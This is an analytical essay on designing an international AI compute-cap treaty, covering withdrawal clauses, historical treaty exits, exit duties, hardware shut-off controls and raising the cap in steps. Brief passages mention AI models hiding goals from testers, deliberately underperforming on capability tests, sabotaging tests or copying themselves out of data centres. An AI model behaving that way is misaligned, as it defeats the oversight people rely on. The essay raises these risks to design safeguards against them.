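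This suggests using two notice periods. A state would normally have to give twelve months' notice, but only four if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was building a site above a stated size. Norland would still decide whether to leave, and the technical body's finding would affect only how much notice it had to give. One weakness is that Norland's evidence might come from spies it wouldn't want to expose to an international agency. Confirming a threat would also make the shorter notice period available to every member at the same time, including any that had been looking for an excuse to leave.

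### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties, since only 191 of the 5,416 concluded after 1945 had lost a member. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, and 14% of those concluded from 1945 to 1949 had done so.

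Many of these exits were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention after joining its replacement. Exits from international organisations are also uncommon. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* reports 488 between 1914 and 2022, with no rise in the last 10 to 15 years.

These averages probably understate the risk of withdrawal from an AI treaty, which would restrict something its members badly want. States have used the exit clause in four of the nine treaties in Finke's survey: the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Finke chose prominent treaties rather than a random sample, but an AI moratorium would have more in common with them than with a labour convention.

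In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Security Council called on it to reconsider, and North Korea entered talks with the United States. It suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with effect from the next day. It claimed to have served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. According to Finke, its stated reasons were hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. At that year's NPT meeting, the chairman avoided ruling on the matter by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

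The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. This helps a state that has changed its mind, but it also makes it easy to use notice as a threat. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, won the changes it wanted to airlines' liability, and then revoked the notice. An AI treaty should at least require a state that revokes its notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. Otherwise Norland could revoke its notice a day before the twelve months ended and later leave with only one more day's notice.

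**The United States and the ABM Treaty.** The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. Those threats had been growing for years, so they were hard to describe as extraordinary events. President Putin called the decision a mistake but didn't dispute the right to leave. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Russia then announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear missiles, and on 15 June the United States began building missile silos in Alaska.

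In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The extraordinary event it cited was a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. It also suspended its own obligations immediately, so the notice period did little to restrain it. The United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned sixteen days after its withdrawal took effect in August.

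Both American withdrawals show how much a state can prepare before its treaty obligations end. The consequences were limited because missiles take years to build and deploy, but a major training run can take only weeks.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets a state leave without citing extraordinary events, but the state must fully explain its reasons and wait six months. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026.

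If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, the landmine treaty keeps it bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it couldn't leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this.

The rule is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want mines. But it also gives a frightened government a reason to leave early, since it may be unable to leave once it is attacked. An AI treaty with such a rule would create the same incentive, and a government might leave years early because it expected a war that never came. The rule would also affect states very unevenly. The United States is often involved in some armed conflict, so its lawyers would have to either accept that it could rarely leave or argue that most of its military operations didn't count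 as armed conflicts.

### Who inside a government can decide

According to Helfer's *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, the executive usually decides on withdrawal alone. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but the Constitution has no rule about leaving one. When President Carter moved to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In 1979, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who holds the power to withdraw. In 2002, a federal court dismissed a similar lawsuit by 32 members of the House over the ABM Treaty.

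Congress has tried to limit this power, with little success so far. It passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the president gave notice under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. Other governments couldn't safely assume that a similar law would keep an American president in an AI treaty.

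A president can also bring the United States into many agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote by concluding them as executive agreements, which still bind the country under international law. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way in 2016. The country left under his successor, rejoined under the next president, and left again in January 2026.

If presidents can also withdraw from a ratified treaty on their own, the legal difference between a treaty and an executive agreement is smaller than it first appears, and smaller than the political difference. Winning 67 votes in the Senate normally takes support from both parties, so a later president who withdrew would be abandoning a treaty that members of their own party had voted for. Leaving a treaty is also harder to reverse, since a successor might need another 67 votes to rejoin. An executive agreement may have had no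 support beyond one president's party, and the next president can drop it without overcoming opposition in Congress. The Iran nuclear deal was weaker still, because it was only a political commitment.

Whether Congress writes the compute cap into a statute may matter more than the form of the agreement. Helfer points out that a withdrawal can end a state's international obligations while the same rules stay in force at home. If the cap were in a statute, American companies would still have to obey it after the president left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. If the cap rested on an executive order, the president could cancel it on the same day.

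The treaty could require the leaving state's legislature to approve any notice of withdrawal. The parliaments of all five countries that left the landmine ban voted to leave, in open debates that gave other governments additional warning. But the requirement would restrain some countries more than others. China's constitution gives the standing committee of its legislature the power to abrogate treaties, and that committee does not vote against the Communist Party's leaders. American negotiators could reasonably object that the rule would slow only the United States.

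### Whether the right to leave attracts members

Helfer argues that exit clauses encourage more states to join a treaty and may let them accept stricter limits, because a government that can leave risks less by signing. But states may later leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and those that want to cooperate may invest less in a treaty they don't expect to last. Notice periods are a compromise that lets states leave, but not immediately. Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that details such as notice periods keep exit clauses from disrupting cooperation.

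Peacock and colleagues tested part of this claim on 619 environmental agreements. About 34% required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, only about 2% required more, and about 36% had no notice period. The researchers modelled which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014, allowing for factors such as the agreement's subject and how many states had already joined.

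Agreements that required more than twelve months' notice had about ten times the odds of gaining another signature as those that required exactly twelve, and agreements that required less had about a sixth of the odds. At face value, this suggests that states prefer a treaty that others can't leave quickly, and it favours MIRI's twelve months over Finke's four.

But 2% of 619 is only about a dozen agreements, and in the previous decade a notice period of more than twelve months was associated with fewer signatures. An effect that reverses between decades is a poor basis for drafting a treaty. States also help write many of the agreements they sign, so the exit clause may reflect which states were going to join anyway.

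Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer notice periods they have accepted before. A state's odds of signing a new agreement roughly doubled if it had already signed four with the same notice period rather than one. This would also favour twelve months, which diplomats have seen many times, though governments would surely think harder about an AI moratorium than about a routine environmental agreement.

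Finke would include an exit clause mainly because a state outside the treaty might catch up. If no such state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave the clause out. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversy over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The naval treaty is a weak precedent for having no exit, because Japan was free to end it once the minimum term was over. States have also left organisations that had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as temporary. A state that left an AI treaty could return just as easily, but by then it might have trained the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

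Finke's condition would also be hard to meet for long. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a state that needed 100,000 chips to catch up when the treaty was signed would need about 400 five years later. Parties to a five-year treaty might be confident that no outsider could catch up before it ended, but nobody could promise that for twenty years. Norland might also want to leave because it suspects another member of cheating but can't prove the material breach that would let it suspend the treaty lawfully.

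A short treaty can reasonably ban withdrawal during its term if its members include every country with a serious AI industry and those countries will still sign. A treaty meant to last for decades needs an exit clause, and twelve months' notice is a better default than four if the leaving state can't build data centres during that year.

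## What a departing state would still owe

Under most treaties, a departing state's duties end with its notice period. The MIRI agreement would instead require a state to give up the means of building advanced AI before leaving, and would still let the remaining members act against it afterwards, by force if necessary.

### What Article XV requires during the notice year

Suppose Norland gives its twelve months' notice on 1 January 2031. It has 100,000 H100 chips and a factory that makes advanced processors.

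During that year, Norland must help the technical body and officials from the United States and China certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves, including any system above the agreement's training thresholds. Norland would therefore lose the ability to run older models of that size, which members may keep using.

Norland must also hand over every cluster larger than 16 H100s to custody that the Executive Council approves, or make it permanently inoperable. Its 100,000 chips would be worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The same rule applies to equipment for making advanced chips, which the agreement defines as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That definition covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a country like South Korea could lose much of its chip industry by leaving.

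Norland could not escape its obligations by splitting its chips into groups of 16 and storing them in separate buildings, because officials would still have to certify that it could not train a dangerous system. But officials could not confiscate what Norland's researchers know, and they could never be sure of finding every copy of a model. If Norland obtained new chips later, it could resume development with that knowledge and any remaining copies.

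Article XV sets no timetable within the year. Norland could keep its clusters running until December and then claim it had run out of time to dismantle them. The article also doesn't make the exit depend on certification, so Norland could argue that it was free on 1 January 2032 with half its chips still in place. A better clause would require Norland to switch off its large clusters within days of giving notice, and would delay the exit until the technical body had certified the result.

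*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the same duties, except that an international agency approves the custody. Having the council approve it creates a problem when a council member leaves. If the United States withdrew, it would keep its seat during its notice year, and because the council acts by consensus, the United States could veto every custodian proposed for its own chips. It would then have to destroy the chips or break the agreement.

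### Why the authors want exit to be this hard

Scher and colleagues argue that if one country left and raced towards superintelligence, others might follow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds, in a post on the forum LessWrong, that departing members would be especially dangerous because the coalition should include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware.

The evidence on whether one state's exit leads to others is mixed. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and Finke finds that no other state has used the agreement's exit clause. But Russia abandoned START II the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. An AI treaty looks more like the arms control case, because a rival's exit would directly threaten the other members' security.

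The duties are also meant to protect the departing state. If inspectors have confirmed that Norland can't build a dangerous system, other governments have much less reason to attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record" of withdrawal clauses.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the MIRI agreement allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. A member needs credible evidence that Norland is carrying out, or is about to carry out, prohibited activities, so leaving the treaty is not enough to trigger them. But the agreement presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, could be enough.

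Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage Norland's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat has gone. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government.

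One member can do all this without anyone's prior approval. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States could presumably block a finding against itself if it had carried out the strike. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but Norland would no longer be a member and might well retaliate.

The threat to bomb data centres is believable against a country like Norland but much less so against the United States or China, since bombing a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war.

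### What the law would allow

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty has no further duty to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Its exit does not undo rights and legal situations that the treaty has already created. If Norland handed over its chips in October 2031, it could not demand them back in January. If it instead kept them, in breach of Article XV, it would still be responsible for that breach after leaving.

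It is less clear whether a departing state could acquire new chips. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that such a state forgoes the right to AI infrastructure, but Article XV doesn't commit Norland to going without it. Norland could reasonably argue that it was free to build another data centre in 2033. Article 70 lets a treaty provide otherwise, so drafters could state that the compute cap binds a departing state for another ten years. That would be clearer, though Norland might object that it would then gain little by leaving.

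Under Article 34 of the Convention, a treaty can't create obligations for a state that never joined unless that state consents. Sixty governments can agree to stop selling chips to such a state, but their agreement can't remove its right not to be attacked. Norland's position is weaker because it accepted Article XV when it joined. Its lawyers would reply that its consent ended when it left.

Even consent may not settle the matter, because Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state, whatever a separate treaty provides. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, which might well include a superintelligence project, but this takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are permanent members, so each could veto force against itself. Russia, France or Britain could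 veto force against Norland.

Without the Council, members would have to rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII cites Article 51 and adds that self-defence against superintelligence may require acting first. Some governments, including that of the United States, already hold that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. But a training run is not an attack in any ordinary sense, and Norland's developers would probably mean no harm. A strike on them would need a new reading of the law, which many governments would reject.

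Article XII might even endanger the rest of the agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside even by agreement. International lawyers generally count the ban on aggression as one. In such a case, Article 44 does not allow a court to strike only the offending clause, so Norland could argue that the whole agreement was void from the start. A court would more likely read Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already allows. Drafters could remove the doubt by stating that limit in the article.

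### Whether a state would join on these terms

A government might refuse to sign a treaty that it can leave only by giving up its AI industry. It would have to trust that every later government would also want to stay, and that no rival would ever capture the technical body. The terms might also encourage cheating, because a government that wanted to race would lose all its chips if it withdrew openly, but would lose nothing if it ran a secret project that inspectors never found.

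The terms also treat a state that leaves worse than one that never joined. If Norland had stayed outside, it would have faced the same export bans and Protective Actions but kept its 100,000 chips. This gives a cautious government a reason to delay joining. The advantage of waiting shrinks with time, because AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years and an outsider would struggle to replace them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also make waiting less attractive by banning imports of AI services from outsiders and offering members access to shared computing clusters.

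The best reply to the objection is that an easy exit would be open to every member. Suppose that eight members, including Norland, have an AI industry, and that the treaty collapses if any of them leaves. Each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to leave at some point. If they can leave without any duties, the treaty has a 43% chance of surviving. If exit duties cut each country's chance of leaving to 2%, that rises to 85%.

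If Norland values the treaty's survival at 100, the duties are worth 42 to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Norland will want to leave, and that it then loses 300 because of the duties, either in lost industry or by staying against its will. The expected loss is 30, so Norland should accept the duties. If it values the treaty's survival at only 50, the benefit falls to 21 and it should refuse. Governments that fear AI would therefore want heavy duties on departing states, including themselves, and the rest would not sign. The example assumes that the duties keep states in, which nobody has tested.

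Drafters could make the terms easier to accept without greatly weakening the deterrent to withdrawal. The other members could buy Norland's chips at market price, since the aim is to remove the chips rather than to fine Norland. They could also store the chips under seal in another country and return them if Norland rejoined.

### Nuclear material and Resolution 1887

The closest precedent concerns nuclear exports. A country can import a reactor and fuel as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then leave and use them for weapons. After North Korea left, European and other governments proposed that a departing state should return or dismantle what it had obtained for peaceful use. Many non-aligned states resisted, arguing that the treaty's withdrawal article already contained all the conditions for leaving.

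The Security Council took up the idea in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The resolution has three provisions on withdrawal:

- The Council will address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and a state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
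- It "encourages" exporters to require buyers to accept a right of return. If the buyer ends or breaks its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the exporter could demand its material and equipment back.
- It "urges" exporters to require that inspections of the exported items continue even if the buyer ends that agreement.

The right of return would also cover plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer had made with the imports, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* explains. The White House said the provisions were meant to deter withdrawal.

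The resolution uses the words "encourages" and "urges," which create no obligation. Any duty to return nuclear supplies therefore depends on what exporters put in their contracts. US law had already required nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return since 1978. Finke notes that only North Korea has used the NPT's exit clause, so no departing state has yet had to return anything under the resolution, and it's impossible to tell whether the resolution has deterred any state from leaving.

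A right of return would have done little about North Korea itself, because the plutonium for its first bombs came from a reactor it had built at home and fuelled with its own uranium. The MIRI agreement avoids this gap by covering all large clusters, wherever the chips came from. It also requires much more of Norland, which would have to surrender things it had made or paid for in full.

An AI treaty could still borrow the idea. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. Those countries' governments could require every foreign buyer to accept a right of return on the chips if its country leaves the treaty. These contracts would be separate from the treaty, so they would still apply after Norland left. They would work badly against China, which makes some of its own chips, and hardly at all against the United States.

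### What sanctions on North Korea achieved

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme only after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, when it also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty. After a second test, the Council repeated the demand in *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874* (2009). North Korea did neither, and had carried out four more tests by the end of 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

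The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls the sanctions on North Korea crippling and offers them as a model, but Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. They may have discouraged other countries from following North Korea's example, though many of those countries did not want nuclear weapons anyway.

Scher and colleagues also cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Security Council imposed them under the UN Charter, which binds North Korea as a UN member, and it could have done the same if North Korea had never joined the NPT. The case shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a state from the Security Council, but not that the treaty's other members can punish a former member on their own authority.

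Almost four years passed between North Korea's exit and those sanctions. A delay that long would matter far more with AI, because Norland could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a month if it kept its 100,000 chips.

### Barriers built into the hardware

Because penalties may fail, Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make leaving physically harder. They leave all three out of their exit article, which they say sticks to minimal deterrence.

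One option is for the United States and China to install shut-off controls in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. Another is to license new chips so that they stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. The third is to put important data centres in other countries, whose authorities could confiscate or destroy them if the owner's government left the treaty.

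These barriers have a large advantage over Protective Actions. Disabling a chip remotely kills nobody and is far less likely than an air strike to start a war. It could also work against the United States or China, whereas bombing realistically could not.

The power to switch off another country's chips could be misused. If China could switch off American chips, it could threaten to do so during a crisis over Taiwan, when hospitals and banks might depend on them. Licences are somewhat safer if they need the approval of, say, three countries out of five, because no single rival could then block them. A host country could also leave the treaty, or seize the data centres on its soil for its own use.

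Without other controls, licences would also have to be very short to prevent a breakout. Norland's 100,000 chips could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. With a week left on their licences, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the cap. Inspectors would still have to monitor how the chips were used, and would need the power to cancel a licence at once. Older chips without the locks would need separate monitoring until they wore out.

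The technology for monitoring chips and shutting them off remotely is unfinished. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit, and a government planning to leave would have months to look for them. Even so, their agreement lists remote shut-off among the methods inspectors may use to verify compliance. Finke hopes countries will build such controls, but designs his proposal to work without them.

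### What the remaining members should do

If the United States left the sixty-party MIRI agreement, the other 59 would still have to obey the cap.

Article XV has no special rule for the exit of a leading power. If the United States withdrew, China would be the only member of the Executive Council unless the council had already admitted others. As the only member, China could raise the cap or rewrite the agreement for everyone, and it would have to pay the whole regular budget. Nobody could lawfully start a training run that needs both countries' approval until China changed the approval rule.

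Drafters can specify that when a state leaves, the treaty continues for the remaining members, suspends the cap, or ends for everyone, as the Washington Naval Treaty did after Japan gave notice. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier game, in which each country gets 3 a year if both comply. It assumes the United States leaves, keeps its chips and races.

| Clause | United States, per year | China, per year | The other 58 members |
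|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty continues | 5 | 0, until China leaves too | Cap and inspections still apply |
| Cap is suspended | 1 | 1 | No cap, but inspections continue |
| Treaty ends | 1 | 1 | No cap and no inspections |

If the treaty stays in force after the United States withdraws, the United States gains an advantage, at least until China can withdraw too. The other two clauses remove that advantage because they would free China to race on the same day. They would not deter a government that believed its rival was already cheating, because racing would then raise its payoff from 0 to 1.

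Only the departure of a leading power should suspend or end the treaty. If each of sixty members had a 2% chance of leaving in a given year, and any exit ended the treaty, the treaty would have a 30% chance of lasting the year. If only an American or Chinese exit could end it, the chance would be 96%.

If a US withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone, the United States would also have less reason to honor its duty to disarm. It would have to give up its chips during its notice year, and China would be free to use its own when that year ended. No American government would accept that, so the United States would probably keep its chips and break the treaty. If it did disarm, China would not need to fear a race with the United States, so the cap should stay in place for everyone else.

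The treaty could therefore make the outcome depend on whether the technical body certifies that the United States has disarmed. If the body certifies this, the treaty would continue unchanged. If it cannot, the remaining members could vote to suspend the cap for six months at a time, while keeping the chip register, the inspections and the ban on research into more efficient training. A country that has given notice of withdrawal should have no vote on certification or suspension.

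Members could also raise the cap, but only as far as the departed state had gone. The United States, Britain and France tried something similar with warships in their London treaty of 1936, which let them exceed its limits if an outsider did. Japan refused to join or to reveal its plans, and in 1938 the three raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. For AI, this approach would keep the members under a common limit and their chips under inspection, but the most reckless country would set that limit. It makes sense for governments whose main fear is falling behind a rival. Governments that expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, would do better to keep the cap and focus on stopping the state that left.

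## Lifting the limits in steps

Suppose the sixty parties adopted their cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and decide in 2034 that development can resume. They could abolish the cap in one day, or they could raise it in steps and test the new systems after each increase.

### Why ending the cap in one day could cause a jump

A cap on training doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips. Suppose that by 2034 one company has 2.3 million H100s, which it uses to serve existing models. At 16-bit precision and half their peak speed, those chips can perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If the cap ended that year, the company could immediately start a training run 10,000 times as large as the largest one previously allowed. If the parties instead raised the cap tenfold each January, starting in 2034, it would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2037, after four steps.

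The factor of 10,000 overstates how unfamiliar the new system would be, because models trained before the halt stay in use under the MIRI agreement. If the strongest of them took 10^27 FLOP to train, the new run would use only ten times as much computation as a model people already had experience with.

Better training methods can accumulate too. The MIRI agreement limits larger runs to methods on an approved list, so any better method researchers found during the halt would go unused until the halt ended. If new methods tripled training efficiency each year, six years of unused methods would make training 3^6 = 729 times as efficient. The table shows how far the first big run could exceed the strongest existing model, counting both chips and methods. It assumes that 2028 hardware could support a run of 10^27 FLOP.

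| | Methods improve threefold a year | A research ban holds gains to 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows to support 10^28 FLOP | 7,300 times | 30 times |
| Hardware stays at its 2028 level | 730 times | 3 times |

In this example, a research ban therefore shrinks the jump far more than a chip freeze does. The MIRI agreement restricts research on both better chips and better methods, but companies could still make more of the existing chips, so the agreement would fall somewhere in the right-hand column if the ban worked. Governments could also prevent unused methods from accumulating by letting developers use each new one as soon as someone finds it, but then models trained under the cap would become more capable every year.

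### How fast progress might be afterwards

Nobody has lifted a cap like this, so the evidence comes from models of how AI progress responds to computing power. The main worry is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating.

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, applied such a model to Plan A, under which the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added computing power would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

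The estimate for a single tenfold change is uncertain. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) puts the effect at a factor of six, with an 80% chance that it lies between 3.5 and 8. If that range held over four tenfold increases, a year would shrink to between two hours and two and a half days. These figures are hard to take literally, because a large training run alone takes weeks, and a relationship that holds for one tenfold change may not hold for four in a row.

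There are also reasons to expect a smaller jump. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on scale. If that is right, researchers working under a low cap would find fewer useful methods and couldn't be sure those methods worked in large models. Another commenter, discussing *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on LessWrong, argued that radically better designs that need little computation have been rare. A company would also risk a great deal of money on a single run 10,000 times larger than its last. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 and came out almost three years later.

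These arguments make an explosion lasting a few hours look unlikely, but they don't show that abolishing the limits would be safe. A company in a race might accept the financial risk, and even a jump that took three months would be over before most governments could agree on a response.

How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous development would have been anyway. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, stockpiling chips could create a new danger.

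### Raising the cap one step at a time

Finke expects the parties to raise the limits gradually, in steps. Each step would depend on a relaxation condition, but the treaty would also need to specify how large the steps are and what happens between them.

In January 2034, for example, the parties raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP. A developer with 10,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in 23 days. The treaty's technical staff then spend three months testing the model in a guarded data centre, where outsiders can't use it. If it passes, a limited number of customers use it for six months while inspectors record any serious failures. In December the staff publish their findings, and the parties vote on whether to raise the cap again. If the vote fails, the cap stays at 10^25.

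The staff should allow new methods and extra computation in separate steps. If the first step raised the cap tenfold and also legalised six years of accumulated methods, it would amount to a 7,290-fold increase. It would be safer to let developers repeat familiar runs with the old methods first, then allow new methods without raising the cap. If a model then behaved badly, researchers would also have a better idea why.

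Once research resumes, each yearly step also allows a larger advance than the rise in the cap alone. With methods improving threefold a year, a tenfold rise in the cap allows a thirtyfold advance. To keep each advance to tenfold, the parties could raise the cap by a factor of only 3.3 each year, and reaching 10^28 would take eight steps instead of four.

The schedule should set a minimum wait, because some problems will take longer than a year to fix. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. He also warns of failures that stay hidden until it's too late, because a capable AI system could conceal its goals from testers. Small steps help less against that danger, because they limit how far a new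 system exceeds the last one people tested but can't show that the tested system wasn't hiding its goals.

Steps give opponents more chances to stop the release. If each of the four votes has a 90% chance of passing, the cap reaches 10^28 on schedule only 66% of the time. On the growth figures used earlier, three extra years of limits would also leave the economy up to 3% smaller. Norland might reasonably object to accepting that loss when the systems had passed every test, though it would still get some of the benefit of better AI at each step.

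### Going back to the old limit

Neither MIRI text sets out a procedure for reversing an increase in the cap. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could use the thirty-day emergency power to restore the old cap, but the United States and China would both have to approve the change for it to last longer. If China's companies had profited most from the increase, China could withhold its approval, and the higher cap would return after thirty days.

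*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a better arrangement for a single AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting risk thresholds in advance at which development must halt, and letting both the technical staff and the leadership order an emergency pause. It also calls for protected channels through which staff can report concerns. In a treaty, the thresholds could include:

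- Testers find that a model has hidden a dangerous ability or sabotaged a test.
- A model copies itself out of its data centre, or someone steals it.
- AI speeds up AI research by more than a stated factor.
- A government blocks inspectors from a large cluster.

An inspector who saw one of these could stop the run for a few days. The head of the technical body could then return every party to the previous step until the next yearly meeting, where a simple majority could confirm the return. Neither of the two leading powers could then cancel it alone. The treaty's staff should hold this authority because a developer's own managers would lose money by using it.

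Lowering the cap stops only new training runs. A model already trained with 10^26 FLOP will still exist after the cap returns to 10^25, so the treaty must also require developers to stop using it and place it under seal. That is possible only if every copy is in a monitored data centre. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of a model trained at a new step, at least until the parties have confirmed that step.

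The chips remain as well. A government that disagreed with the return could use them to break out, and the more steps the parties had taken, the more chips it would probably have.

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The most detailed plan for lifting the limits gradually is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It is a year-by-year story about what governments should do. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. Axios quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

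In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They declare their chips and pause training new models. Training resumes in January 2030, once they trust their protections against model theft. Larsen, another co-author, says the date isn't essential and the countries could stay paused if they clearly lacked confidence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the countries were very certain that the systems were aligned, they would give them authority over matters such as nuclear weapons,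 and superintelligence would follow.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap but not a ceiling on capabilities. However, governments can measure compute from the chips, while they can measure capability only by testing the model, which may perform badly on purpose.

To make its limits work, Plan A would require AI companies to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves. Governments could then discuss any research that worried them and agree to ban it. Publication would also let dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controlled the most powerful systems.

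The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could respond only by starting a process that destroyed its own data centres too. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the story it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but each side keeps its older chips in safe storage, and China has only a tenth as many of these. China might therefore do better to join the race than to carry out the threat.

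Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting capabilities rise through better software. If that proved unsafe, governments could bring more chips into use, whereas chips that had already been built would be very hard to get rid of. The drawbacks are that secret projects can copy software more easily than hardware, and that larger models which reason in readable text may be easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. Larsen lists a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power as worth developing, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

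The authors don't claim that governments are likely to adopt their plan or that it is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5% to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

### A slowdown compared with a halt and reopening

The AI Futures Project also describes "Plan S", a halt to all frontier progress for at least a few years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the version its authors like best, in which the world stops making AI more capable, then resumes after several years of planning.

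The authors think a halt is better if the deal is stable and stronger AI would either add little to safety research or add more danger than help. They think a slowdown is better if the deal is unstable and researchers can safely use stronger AI early on. They are uncertain which is better overall, but think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

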